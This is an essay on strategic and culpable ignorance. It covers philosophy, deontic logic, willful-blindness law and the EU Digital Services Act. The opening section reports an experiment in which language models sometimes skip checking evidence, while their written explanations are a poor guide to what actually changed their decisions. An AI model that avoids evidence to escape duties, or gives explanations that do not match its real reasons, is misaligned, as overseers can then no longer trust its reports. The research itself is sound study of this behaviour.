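The lower half of the table is harder to explain as avoidance. When models lost 60 points for looking, adding a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus more likely to look, and they looked most often when the prompt also mentioned delay or cancellation. The results were similar in the main experiment's extreme condition, where asking for the evidence could get the project cancelled. GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet almost always asked, and o3 asked more often than it otherwise did. Tafveez suggests that words like "required"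 and "mandatory" may make looking seem like part of the procedure, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

For this test, Tafveez deliberately included some scenarios in which the models had looked less often when the evidence was unspecified, so the percentages don't estimate how often models would look in general. The comparisons between conditions are more informative, because each scenario appeared in all six.

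### The reasons the models gave

After each decision, the model wrote a few sentences explaining it. Another AI model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, classified at least 92 percent of these explanations as weighing costs against benefits and found none that described ignorance as useful. Two people who classified a sample of 90 explanations agreed with Gemini more than 90 percent of the time.

However, an explanation counted as strategic ignorance only if it presented not knowing as an advantage, for instance because a discovery would force a delay. A model that skipped the evidence for that reason but wrote only that the cost wasn't worth it would have counted as weighing costs and benefits.

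The explanations were also a poor guide to what changed the decisions. When Tafveez raised the probability of a problem, at least 92 percent of Sonnet's explanations mentioned the change, but only 30 percent of its decisions changed. Replacing vague background material with a possible report changed 48 to 80 percent of selected decisions, but only 20 to 68 percent of the models' explanations mentioned this. So the lack of openly strategic explanations is weak evidence about why the models skipped.

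A model is also less likely to forget to look in SAFE than in most real work. Each prompt describes the evidence and gives its price, and the model must answer "inspect" or "skip". Exley and Kessler similarly had people first decide whether to look and then choose an option, which cut avoidance by about half. On a long task, an AI agent would usually have to notice for itself that something needed checking, so it could fail to look without having decided not to.

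## When an agent ought to know, and when ignorance is its fault

An agent can be at fault for failing to look even if it never decided not to. In the examples by Pacuit and colleagues, the hospital has no excuse for not knowing about Mary's heart attack, while Uma does have an excuse for not knowing that her neighbour is ill.

The hospital's duty to know that Mary is having a heart attack doesn't follow from the definition of a knowledge-based obligation. Under that definition, a hospital that never checked on its patients would have very few duties. Pacuit and colleagues' logic deals with duties that depend on what an agent knows, which they distinguish from "epistemic obligations", which concern what an agent ought to know. In an epistemic obligation, K ("the agent knows") is part of the duty's content rather than its condition. If h stands for "Mary is having a heart attack", the hospital's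 duty appears to be O(Kh), "it ought to be that the hospital knows that Mary is having a heart attack".

### The guard and the robbery

Lennart Åqvist showed in 1967 that formulas like this have an absurd consequence. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)*, a bank is being robbed, and Jones, the guard, ought to know that it is. Let r stand for "the bank is being robbed" and K for "Jones knows that".

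1. r (the bank is being robbed)
2. O(Kr) (Jones ought to know that it is being robbed)
3. Kr → r (if Jones knows it, it is true)
4. O(Kr) → O(r) (from line 3)
5. O(r) (from lines 2 and 4)

So the bank ought to be robbed. By the same steps, Mary ought to have a heart attack.

Line 3 holds because only what is true can be known. Line 4 applies the rule of standard deontic logic that if φ logically implies ψ, then O(φ) implies O(ψ). The rule follows from reading O as "true in every acceptable situation". If Jones knows about a robbery in every acceptable situation, then there is a robbery in every one of them.

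The derivation never uses line 1. Jones ought to know about the robbery only because one is taking place, but line 2 omits that condition. One way to avoid the paradox is to put the condition back and write O(Kr | r), which means that Jones knows about the robbery in the best of the situations that contain one. The same reasoning then gives only O(r | r), which means that the best situations with a robbery have a robbery in them.

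For this to work, the comparison has to include situations in which Jones knows more than he does now. Grossi and colleagues define conditional duties by comparing only states that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. If Jones hasn't noticed the robbery, he is unaware of it in all those states, so under their formula he has no duty to know about it.

Hulstijn, in *Need to Know*, changes what Jones has to know. He replaces knowledge that something is so with knowledge of the answer to a question, such as whether the bank is being robbed, or who has the keys. Jones knows whether there is a robbery if he knows that there is one or knows that there isn't, so his duty becomes

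O(Kr ∨ K¬r)

This implies only O(r ∨ ¬r) about the bank, that it ought to be either robbed or not robbed, which is harmless. A duty to know whether something is happening also applies when it isn't, which suits a hospital that has to be aware of its patients "at all times". When a robbery does take place, Jones can fulfil the duty only by learning of it. The paradox would return if O(Kr) followed from that, but in standard deontic logic it doesn't, because the robbery is treated as a fact and not as something that ought to be the case.

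Logicians could instead give up the rule behind line 4. But people use that rule to make reasonable inferences, for example that a guard who ought to patrol the building and lock the doors ought to lock the doors. Logicians would also have to find another reading of O, because the rule follows from reading O as "true in every acceptable situation".

### What other people may expect

None of these formulas explains why the hospital has a duty to know about Mary but Uma has no duty to know about her neighbour. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg explains such differences by what other people may legitimately expect. On his account, someone should have known p if she doesn't know it, another person has, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what she knows, and she can meet that expectation only by knowing p.

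It can be true that an agent ought to have known something even if her evidence at the time gave her no way of knowing it. Suppose a doctor hasn't opened a medical journal for ten years and prescribes a drug that researchers have since found to be dangerous. Nothing she has read or seen points to the danger, but her patients may still expect her to know about it.

Goldberg finds two main sources of legitimate expectations. One is participation in a legitimate social practice. Hospitals admit patients partly to watch over them, so Mary is entitled to expect the staff to notice a heart attack, but no practice among neighbours entitles Uma's neighbour to expect her to monitor his health. The other is moral and epistemic standards that apply to people generally. A driver who reverses down a lane ought to know whether a child is behind the car, whatever the local customs are.

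Expecting something in this sense is different from predicting it. Mary's sister has a right to expect that somebody will notice the heart attack, even if she has good evidence that the ward is badly run and predicts that nobody will.

The account depends heavily on what counts as "legitimate". In an established profession, training and custom settle much of what people may expect. The first firm to demolish buildings with robots would have few customs of its own, so its neighbours would have to appeal to the general standards, which are much less specific about how certain the robot must be that a room is empty.

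### Failing to know and failing to check

Suppose two doctors each prescribe a drug their patient is allergic to. The first asked about allergies, read the patient's records and ordered the usual test, which failed to detect the allergy. The second did none of this. Neither doctor knew about the allergy, but most people would excuse the first and blame the second. Since the doctors differ in what they did, not in what they knew, the second doctor's fault seems to be that she didn't check properly. A third doctor who skipped the same checks would have made the same mistake even if her patient had no allergy for her to be ignorant of.

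Goldberg could reply that both of the first two doctors should have known, and that the careful one has an excuse. He could also say that patients are entitled to expect only careful inquiry, but then "she should have known" means little more than "she should have checked".

A duty to check doesn't cover every case. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, describes a mother planning her son's birthday party. She phones the other parents to ask about food allergies, and one tells her that his daughter is severely allergic to nuts. After the call she turns to other tasks, forgets what he said and puts nuts in the cake. The girl eats a piece and goes into anaphylactic shock.

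This mother did check. She could have painted a warning sign above the oven or asked her husband to text her every ten minutes, but reasonably careful people don't do such things. If she is still to blame, as Rudy thinks, it is for failing to remember. A critic might answer that she should at least have written the allergy down. Rudy therefore offers a second example, in which a man comes home and fails to notice that his wife has been crying. It is hard to think of any precaution he should have taken beforehand.

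### Tracing blame back to an earlier act

If a host poisons a guest by serving sugar that she doesn't know a stranger has laced with arsenic, her ignorance excuses her. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when the agent is to blame for it, and culpable ignorance excuses what the agent does only partly or not at all.

Holly Smith's 1983 paper on culpable ignorance describes two acts in sequence. In the first, which she calls the benighting act, the agent makes her own knowledge worse or fails to improve it. In the second, she does something wrong because of what she doesn't know. *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (Guerrero 2007) lists the three main types of case Smith distinguished: the agent investigates too little, prevents herself from finding something out later, or draws poor conclusions from the evidence she has. The demolition robot would do these things, respectively, if it left the door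 shut, covered its camera, or heard voices and dismissed them as noise.

Guerrero adds that the agent's earlier conduct must have caused the ignorance. If the room was so dusty that the robot would have seen nothing had it looked, its failure to look isn't why it doesn't know whether the room is occupied. It may still be at fault for starting work.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that very little ignorance is culpable. Rosen's example is a surgeon who orders type B blood for a patient whose blood is type A. She is wrong about the type because his chart has just changed and she hasn't double-checked it, though standard practice requires her to.

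On their argument, as Rudy reconstructs it, the surgeon is to blame for harming the patient only if she is to blame for not knowing his blood type. Nobody can simply decide to know a blood type, so she could control her ignorance only by doing something about it, such as checking the chart. Any blame must therefore come from her failure to check. But she failed to check because she forgot, so she was ignorant then too, and the same question arises about that ignorance. Perhaps she is forgetful and ought to have asked a colleague to remind her. If she forgot to do that too, we have to go back another step to find something to blame her for.

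If the surgeon at some point neglected a precaution that she knew she ought to take, and foresaw what she might fail to learn as a result, the search ends there and she is to blame for everything that followed. Otherwise, it ends at a lapse that she had no earlier obligation to prevent, and she is blameless for that lapse and for everything that followed from it, including the harm to the patient. In Rosen's words, "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act", meaning an act that goes against the agent's own judgement about what she ought to do.

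By this standard, a dictator who saw the button and left it alone is to blame only if she thought at the time that she ought to click it. Rosen concludes that we are rarely, if ever, justified in blaming anyone, because most people who do wrong don't believe at the time that they are acting wrongly overall, and even those who seem to act against their own judgement may have changed their minds just before acting. Negligence law is much stricter about when people are at fault.

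### Two ways to stop the regress

Zimmerman and Rosen's argument depends on two premises that other philosophers reject. One is that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are also to blame for the ignorance. The other is that people never directly control whether they are ignorant.

Guerrero offers a counterexample to the premise about blame. Douglas is thinking of killing a pig for dinner and wonders whether pigs have a moral status that would make this wrong. He thinks about it as carefully as anyone could ask and still doesn't know. He has plenty of other food he would enjoy, but he likes the taste of pork, so he kills the pig. Suppose pigs do have this moral status. Douglas isn't to blame for his ignorance, but he knew he might be doing something seriously wrong and did it anyway. The title of Guerrero's paper is short for the principle that Douglas breaks. Someone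 who knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status is to blame if she kills it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral importance compels her to.

Guerrero says that his argument also works, with suitable changes, for ignorance of ordinary facts. A demolition robot that has looked into a room and seen only dust is in much the same position as Douglas. Its ignorance isn't its fault, but it would be at fault for going ahead with the demolition. The knowledge-conditioned permission also forbids this, though it makes no exception for emergencies.

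In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn attack the same premise with the example of a woman who lists ten tasks for the day. Her guardian angel tells her that she is obligated to do nine of them and obligated not to do the other. She has no idea which task is forbidden, so she stops believing of any particular task that she ought to do it. The angel offers to tell her which one it is, but she declines and does all ten.

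Almost everyone would blame her. But Alvarez and Littlejohn argue that she would be blameless on Zimmerman's view, because she never believed of any particular task that it was wrong, and we aren't told that she thought she ought to accept the angel's offer. Zimmerman could reply that she knowingly did wrong, because she knew that finishing the list would mean doing something forbidden. That reply wouldn't work if the angel had said only that one of the tasks might be forbidden, but turning down the offer would still look irresponsible.

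Alvarez and Littlejohn think that whether an agent is excused depends on whether her conduct shows a lack of concern for the things that make acts right or wrong, such as other people's welfare, and not on whether she regards it as wrong. For example, an employer who knows how badly her demands affect her workers isn't excused by her failure to see that it is wrong to demand so much. They accept that blameless ignorance of ordinary facts, such as the arsenic in the sugar, does excuse.

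Rudy accepts the premise about blame but rejects the one about control. Zimmerman and Rosen assume that people directly control only what they do intentionally and in full awareness of its moral significance. Rudy holds that people directly control whatever they have the ability and a fair opportunity to bring about, even if they don't use that ability. The relevant abilities include remembering, noticing, and recognising and responding to moral reasons. The surgeon was able to remember the chart and nothing prevented her, so she is directly to blame for forgetting it, even if she did nothing knowingly wrong earlier. Rudy allows that she would be more to blame if she had knowingly skipped the check.

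Rudy presumes that ordinary adults have these abilities and a fair opportunity to use them, but evidence can defeat the presumption. A neurological disease may have damaged the surgeon's memory, or she may have been exhausted during her third twelve-hour shift in a row. A record of nearly always forgetting the chart would also count against her having the ability. But that wouldn't automatically excuse her, since she might then have had a duty to ask for reminders.

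He admits that he has no decisive argument against someone who insists on Zimmerman and Rosen's idea of control. He argues that his own idea is plausible and preserves many of our ordinary judgements about blame. But his idea also has trouble with rare lapses. Suppose a careful surgeon remembers the chart 999 times out of 1,000. On the day she forgets, she has the same ability as on every other day, and she doesn't choose to forget. It is hard to identify anything that went wrong except that her very reliable memory happened to fail.

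William FitzPatrick, another critic of Rosen, holds that ignorance is culpable if the agent could reasonably have been expected to avoid it but failed to because they voluntarily exercised vices such as laziness or arrogance. This would explain why a rare lapse seems different from habitual carelessness. Rudy rejects the requirement of vice because a surgeon of excellent character can also be to blame for forgetting a chart.

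### An agent that never suspected it should look

Both Douglas and the woman with the list know that there is something they don't know. An agent who has never thought of the question is a harder case. Guerrero imagines a woman named Jill whose job is to demolish an abandoned house. If it never crosses her mind that somebody might be inside, she hasn't avoided any evidence, because she had no idea there was anything to find out.

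Zimmerman and Rosen hold that Jill is blameless unless her ignorance resulted from something she did earlier, knowing it was wrong. For example, she might have skipped a safety course even though she believed she ought to attend and realised she might miss something like this as a result. If nobody ever offered her a course, they would excuse her no matter how many people die.

Guerrero's principle about killing doesn't apply to Jill either, because she doesn't know that she is ignorant. But he blames her on other grounds. He calls a fact that would make an act impermissible a "blocker" and argues that it is generally unreasonable not to consider obvious blockers. The presence of people in a house is an obvious blocker for demolishing it.

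How much an agent must investigate depends on what the agent is going to do, though Guerrero gives no formula for this. Jack, who only wants to know how many people live in the town, can knock on the door of the same house, put his head in and shout. Jill might have to check every room, perhaps twice. Brandon, who is inviting his neighbours to a party, never needs to wonder whether anyone lives there. Even if Jill and Brandon know equally little about the house and have done equally little to find out, only Jill is at fault for her ignorance.

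Some blockers are so obscure that no one is at fault for overlooking them. Guerrero imagines a man named Clint whose kitchen light has two switches. Using one of them also gives two people in New York City heart attacks, through a hidden chain of causes. Clint has never wondered whether it is permissible to use that switch, and this is reasonable.

Rosen could still ask why Jill's ignorance of her duty to consider the blockers isn't itself an excuse. Guerrero mostly sets this problem aside to concentrate on people who know that they are ignorant. In Jill's case, he relies on the judgement that she is clearly at fault. Most people would probably agree, but Rosen already accepts that his argument overturns many ordinary judgements.

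Rudy argues more directly that if Jill is an ordinary adult and nothing distracted her, she was able to think of the people who might be in the house and had a fair opportunity to do so. Her failure to think of them is therefore enough to make her blameworthy, whether or not she knew she had a duty to consider the question.

Alvarez and Littlejohn would excuse Jill if her ignorance was blameless, since it concerns an ordinary fact. But they also hold that people can be responsible for failing in their duties of inquiry and reasoning even if they don't recognise the failure. Otherwise, they argue, we could hardly ever blame people for beliefs reached by bad reasoning, such as a gambler's belief that a string of losses makes a win more likely. If Jill had a duty to consider whether the house was occupied, her not realising that she had this duty is no defence. We need something like Guerrero's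 obvious blockers or Goldberg's legitimate expectations to decide whether she had it.

A demolition robot whose model leaves out a room's second door can have even less suspicion than Jill that somebody is inside, because it may have ruled that out completely. On Rudy's view, the robot isn't responsible for failing to consider the possibility, because it lacks the ability to. Its designers had that ability, and people in a building are an obvious blocker for anyone who builds a demolition robot, so it makes more sense to ask whether the designers are to blame.

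Agents built on language models are a less clear case, because they often raise questions nobody has asked them. Rudy's presumption covers ordinary adults, so for a model we would need evidence from its past performance in similar situations. Tafveez's experiment doesn't provide this, because every prompt told the model there was evidence to inspect.

### How people and language models judge the uninformed

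Philosophers in this debate mostly assume that blameless ignorance excuses. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) compared how much a patient's ignorance affects the judgements of people and language models. In their scenario, two patients need a kidney, and only one kidney is available. Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure, and Patient A didn't. Patient B has since stopped, and both patients have the same prospects.

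In one version of the story, both patients knew when they chose whether to take up the habit that it could cause kidney failure. In another, they didn't know but could easily have found out, and most people in their community knew. In the last, neither they nor most people around them knew, and they had no easy way of finding out.

Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models on these stories, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on each version. The human answers came from an earlier study that used the same questions. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. Its last column gives the largest difference between the human averages for any two versions.

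| Statement | Models, when patients knew | Models, when patients could not easily have known | Largest difference among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.14 |
| B was responsible for the habit | 6.38 | 3.87 | 0.03 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| If A gets the kidney because of B's habit, that is B's own fault | 3.82 | 1.45 | 0.61 |

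The models judged patients who should have known, because they could easily have found out, much like patients who did know. They were far more lenient only when the information was out of reach. This fits Goldberg's account well, particularly since most people in the community knew about the risk in the "easy access" version. However, that version doesn't show whether the models were responding to the easy access or to what others knew.

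The human participants hardly distinguished between the versions. Averaged across all three, they rated Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.17 and B's fault for not getting the kidney at 4.84. One possible explanation is that participants assumed B knew smoking or heavy drinking was harmful in other ways, since the stories say only that B didn't know about the risk to the kidneys. Some may also have taken "responsible for the kidney failure" to mean only that B's behaviour caused it, though this wouldn't explain the high ratings for fault.

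When choosing who got the kidney, 67.6 percent of the human participants chose Patient A, while the models decided at random 82.6 percent of the time. The models chose Patient A in 24.2 percent of cases when the patients had known about the risk, but in only 7.5 percent when the patients could not easily have known. The patients' knowledge affected the models' decisions as well as their ratings, although the models usually avoided penalising Patient B in every version.

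In further versions, a person or an AI agent had falsely told the patients that the habit did not cause kidney failure. The models rated these patients almost as leniently as those with no access to the information, and the type of adviser made little difference. The stories don't indicate how trustworthy the adviser was, which would matter on most accounts of culpable ignorance because someone who relies on an obviously unreliable source has investigated too little.

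Each model normally saw all the versions in one conversation, which could have highlighted the difference in what the patients knew. But when Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, the models still assigned much less responsibility to patients who had no access to the information.

The "easy access" version could describe a patient who never wondered whether smoking harmed the kidneys, or one who suspected that it did and preferred not to ask. Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse the patient who never wondered but might blame the one who suspected. The legal doctrine of willful blindness likewise applies only to someone who had a suspicion.

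## "Should have known" and willful blindness in law

Criminal courts often have to decide how guilty an uninformed person is, and they do so by grading states of mind. An influential set of grades comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US state legislatures. Under the Code, people are normally guilty of an offence only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently with respect to each of its material elements, which can be conduct, surrounding circumstances or results.

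Suppose someone is in the house that Guerrero's Jill is about to demolish. That person's presence is a circumstance of her act, and the Code's four grades apply to it as follows.

| Grade | What the Code requires | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | She is aware of the circumstance, or believes or hopes that it exists | Jill hopes an enemy of hers is inside |
| Knowingly | She is aware of the circumstance | Jill has just seen a face at the window |
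| Recklessly | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Jill knows that people sometimes sleep there, but doesn't check |
| Negligently | She should be aware of such a risk | It never crosses Jill's mind |

A person causes a result, such as a death, purposely if they consciously aim at it, and knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

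Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on what was in Jill's mind, whereas negligence depends on what she "should have known". The Code makes negligence the lowest grade and doesn't treat a negligent person as if she had known. If a statute doesn't specify a grade, the prosecution has to prove at least recklessness. Some courts have gone further and attributed knowledge to people who failed in a duty to inform themselves, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

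Under the Code, ignorance or a mistake about the facts is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. If Jill never thought about occupants, she has a defence to a charge that requires knowledge or recklessness, but not to one that requires only negligence. If she thought there was a one in ten chance that someone was inside and didn't look, she has a defence only to a charge that requires knowledge. She can hardly call the risk justified when a few minutes' search would have removed it. People who suspect something therefore have a reason to look when recklessness is enough for the offence, but can have a reason not to when it requires knowledge.

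### The grades in stit logic

Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, translates several of these grades into the logic of "seeing to it that". ("Mens rea" is the legal term for a guilty mind.) His agents' actions take effect at the next moment, and a special statement V is true whenever an agent has committed a violation. Let φ stand for "nobody gets hurt". Then [a]φ means that agent a makes sure nobody gets hurt, and K[a]φ means that a does so knowingly. Every duty has the form

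□(condition → [a]V)

so that, whatever a chooses, a commits a violation if the condition is true. Only the condition changes from one grade to another:

- strict liability, where the agent's state of mind is irrelevant: ¬[a]φ
- recklessly: ¬K[a]φ
- a grade between recklessly and knowingly: K¬[a]φ
- knowingly: K[a]¬φ

The table shows how these conditions apply to Jill, assuming that demolishing an empty house hurts nobody and that demolishing a house with an unconscious man inside is certain to hurt him.

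| Jill demolishes the house when | Strict liability | Recklessly | In between | Knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she knows it is empty | No violation | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| she hasn't looked, and it is empty | No violation | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| she hasn't looked, and an unconscious man is inside | Violation | Violation | No violation | No violation |
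| she knows there is a man inside who may or may not get out in time | Violation | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| she knows there is an unconscious man inside | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

If the man in the fourth row gets out, Jill has still committed three of the violations, because she left his safety to him. Broersen also gives a weaker form of strict liability, under which she commits a violation only if she guarantees that somebody gets hurt.

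The condition for "knowingly" works like the knowledge-triggered prohibition, since Jill can avoid a violation by not looking. The condition for "recklessly" works like the knowledge-conditioned permission, since she may demolish only if she knows that nobody will get hurt. This second condition is much stricter than the Code, which requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In the logic, Jill is reckless if she can't rule out that someone will get hurt, however remote the possibility.

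The logic has no separate formula for negligence. Broersen groups negligence with strict liability because the agent's actual knowledge doesn't matter in either case, and he leaves open what a normal person could foresee. But this treats Jill, who never thought of checking, like a worker who searched every room and missed a man hidden behind a false wall. Agents in this logic always know when they don't know something, so it can't describe a person to whom the question has never occurred. That would make it hard to distinguish Jill from the worker by what they were aware of.

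It also leaves out purpose, because it has no symbol for what an agent is trying to achieve. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2022) later added operators for belief and intention. One advantage of the original version is that it makes Åqvist's paradox about the guard harmless. All duties in that version concern actions, so a duty to knowingly keep people safe implies only a duty to keep them safe.

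### A car from Tijuana

If an offence requires knowledge, a smuggler who deliberately avoids finding out what is in the car has an obvious defence, which is that he did not know. English courts began to close this gap in the nineteenth century with the doctrine of willful blindness. The best-known American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Jewell had driven from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. He said that a stranger in a Tijuana bar, who gave his name only as Ray, had offered him $100 to drive the car across the border.

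Jewell testified that he didn't know the marijuana was there. There was evidence that he was lying, but also evidence that he knew about the compartment and deliberately avoided finding out what was in it. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him even if he was unaware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance resulted entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority argued that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable", and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain of. They also worried that many couriers could truthfully testify that they didn't know what they were carrying, and that drug traffickers would exploit this if it were a defence.

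The majority relied on a clause of the Code under which people count as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. Anthony Kennedy, writing for the dissenters, accepted the clause but argued that the jury instruction departed from it in three ways. First, it didn't require Jewell to have thought drugs highly probable. Kennedy imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a wrapped present, which he decides to take home without finding out what is inside. The child is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Second, the instruction left out the exception for people who believe the fact is false, so a jury might have convicted Jewell simply because a reasonable man would have searched the car. Third, it presented willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, but Kennedy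 thought the law could use it only to define knowledge.

Kennedy was outvoted, but the Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both the high-probability requirement and the exception for belief. Under it, jurors also may not find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

### A copied deep fryer

The US Supreme Court set out two requirements for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, wanted to supply fryers to an American firm, so it bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where products don't usually carry US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check its design for patent infringement, but didn't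 tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and reported that the design infringed none of the patents he had found.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe the patent. A lower court had ruled that it was enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the law requires knowledge but that willful blindness can substitute for it. Defendants are willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court found enough evidence that Pentalpha met both conditions. Justice Alito could think of no motive for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to prepare "a claim of plausible deniability".

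Pentalpha chose an investigation that was likely to miss the patent. The demolition robot did the same when it picked a sensor that reported "clear" for many of the occupied rooms. Under the Court's second requirement, this kind of investigation can count against a defendant.

The requirements work less well against people who don't look. The Court objected to the lower court's test partly because it didn't require "active efforts" to avoid knowing. Suppose a site manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that somebody is in a building and orders its demolition without checking. Ten percent isn't a high probability, and failing to check is hardly an active effort to avoid knowing. She may well be reckless, but if the offence requires knowledge, she is still less likely to be convicted if she doesn't look.

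Courts and scholars disagree about both requirements. Simons (2022) argues that the Supreme Court glossed over differences between courts. The Code's clause doesn't require anyone to avoid the truth deliberately, and Simons says that a later Ninth Circuit decision, *United States v. Heredia*, doesn't really require it either, although the court's model instruction does.

In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch (2019) argues that the Code's clause is too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because it leaves out a man who thinks there is a 30 or 40 percent chance of drugs in a suitcase and makes sure not to find out, though he is willfully ignorant. It is too broad because it treats a man as knowing if he puts the chance at 60 percent but has no feasible way to check, though he is merely reckless. Sarch proposes that people are willfully ignorant if they have a sufficiently serious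 suspicion and deliberately fail to take reasonably available steps to find out. How serious the suspicion has to be may depend on the harm at stake, so this definition could cover the site manager.

Defendants can argue that they didn't investigate because it was inconvenient. Heredia said that she hadn't checked her car for drugs because it wasn't safe to stop on the highway. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument but accepted that a choice made under coercion or in an emergency isn't deliberate. Sarch (2017), in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, warns against taking this exception too far, because there is some pressure against investigating in almost every case. If ordinary pressures excused people, hardly anyone would be willfully ignorant.

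### Whether the willfully blind are as guilty as those who know

Courts usually justify the doctrine by claiming that willful blindness is as bad as knowledge. Sarch makes this precise by comparing two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances, except that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The broadest version of the claim, which Sarch finds in most federal courts, is that the willfully ignorant person is always at least as culpable as the one who knows.

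Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court and the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, doubted this. He asked whether a lawyer who avoids finding out that a client is lying in court is really as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He didn't find the answer obvious and thought legislators should decide it. He also pointed out that a company may think there is a high probability that it is infringing a patent and still conclude that it isn't. Simons likewise notes that the doctrine rests on a largely unexamined assumption about what legislatures meant when they required knowledge.

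Some appeals courts restrict the willful blindness doctrine to defendants who stayed ignorant in order to have a defence if they were prosecuted. This would spare people with kinder motives, such as Patty in Sarch's example, who helps her son with a crate and doesn't look inside because she wants to preserve their relationship. But it would also spare people who stay ignorant for money. One defendant in a tax case did so to get and keep clients, and didn't need to think about prosecution.

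Another possible test is whether defendants would have gone ahead if they had known. The legal scholar David Luban describes a "fox", someone who has already decided to do wrong and arranges not to know only in order to have a defence. Luban considers the fox as culpable as any other deliberate wrongdoer. But tests that depend on what people would have done can blame them for their characters. Kenneth Simons gives the example of Deborah, who drives within the speed limit on a Sunday but is so callous that she would carry on even if she thought her driving was much more dangerous. She hasn't behaved recklessly, even though she would behave badly in other circumstances.

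Sarch's own answer relies on a duty to investigate. According to Greenberg's *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch holds that people who suspect an incriminating fact have a duty to inform themselves reasonably about it, and that the willfully ignorant are as culpable as those who know if they culpably violate that duty. They are at fault for acting despite their suspicion and for failing to investigate it. Ferzan's *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant* summarizes the position as the claim that these two kinds of culpability together are equivalent to knowledge. People with a good enough reason not to investigate are guilty only of recklessness for acting despite their suspicion.

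This explains why the reason for not looking matters, but it is less clear why the two faults together should be exactly as culpable as knowledge. A manager who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone is in a building and demolishes it without checking has committed both. Few people would consider her as culpable as a manager who knows that a man is inside and demolishes it anyway. The equivalence is more plausible when the suspicion is strong. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe tried to explain it with an expected-utility model, but *Ignorance Lost* (2018), Sarch's reply, argues that Yaffe's proof doesn't hold in some realistic cases.

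Greenberg suggests that we may not need to find extra fault, because ignorance excuses people only if it explains what they did. If you run over your neighbour's dog because you didn't know it was asleep under your car, your ignorance explains the accident, but if you were too drunk to notice the dog, the drink explains it. Similarly, a shopkeeper who buys suspiciously cheap trainers without asking questions buys them because he wants a quick profit, not because he doesn't know they are stolen.

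This works well for shopkeepers who would have bought the trainers anyway. It works less well for Patty, who in one version of the example wouldn't have helped her son if she had been certain the crate contained something illegal, so her ignorance helps explain what she did. The same may be true of dictators who would have shared the money fairly if they had seen the other player's payoffs. Not looking makes the most difference for these dictators.

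### Laws that start at actual knowledge

Outside the criminal law, legislators sometimes choose a rule that depends on knowledge but imposes no duty to look. The European Union's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) exempts companies that host users' content from liability for illegal material, provided they act quickly to remove it or disable access to it once they have "actual knowledge or awareness" of it. Knowing in a general way that some users store illegal content isn't enough. The Act imposes no general obligation to monitor content or search for illegal activity, although authorities can order a company to act in a specific case.

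A company in this position has a motive not to look, as the demolition robot does under the knowledge-triggered prohibition. If it searches, it may find popular content that it then has to take down, whereas without searching it can leave the content up and keep the exemption.

Companies that searched could also have lost the exemption, because the Act doesn't protect those whose "active role" gives them knowledge of the content or control over it. Article 7 of the Act, *Voluntary own-initiative investigations and legal compliance*, therefore provides that companies don't lose the exemption solely because they voluntarily look for illegal content. According to the Council of the EU's text, they must search diligently and in good faith. But whatever they find still counts as actual knowledge.

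Under the Act, a company can also acquire actual knowledge from someone else's notice, if it is precise and well supported enough for a diligent business to identify the illegal content. The sender plays much the same part as Ann, whose visit gave Uma a duty to treat her father. Notices work for material that offends or harms someone who sees it, but files that circulate only among people who want them may go unreported. Van de Kerkhof argues in *To Host or Not to Host* that the exemption for hosting companies seems to be widening even though they have sophisticated moderation systems.

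American law on child sexual abuse material has a similar gap. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), an online service that obtains actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it to a national tip line as soon as reasonably possible. But it doesn't have to monitor its users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material.

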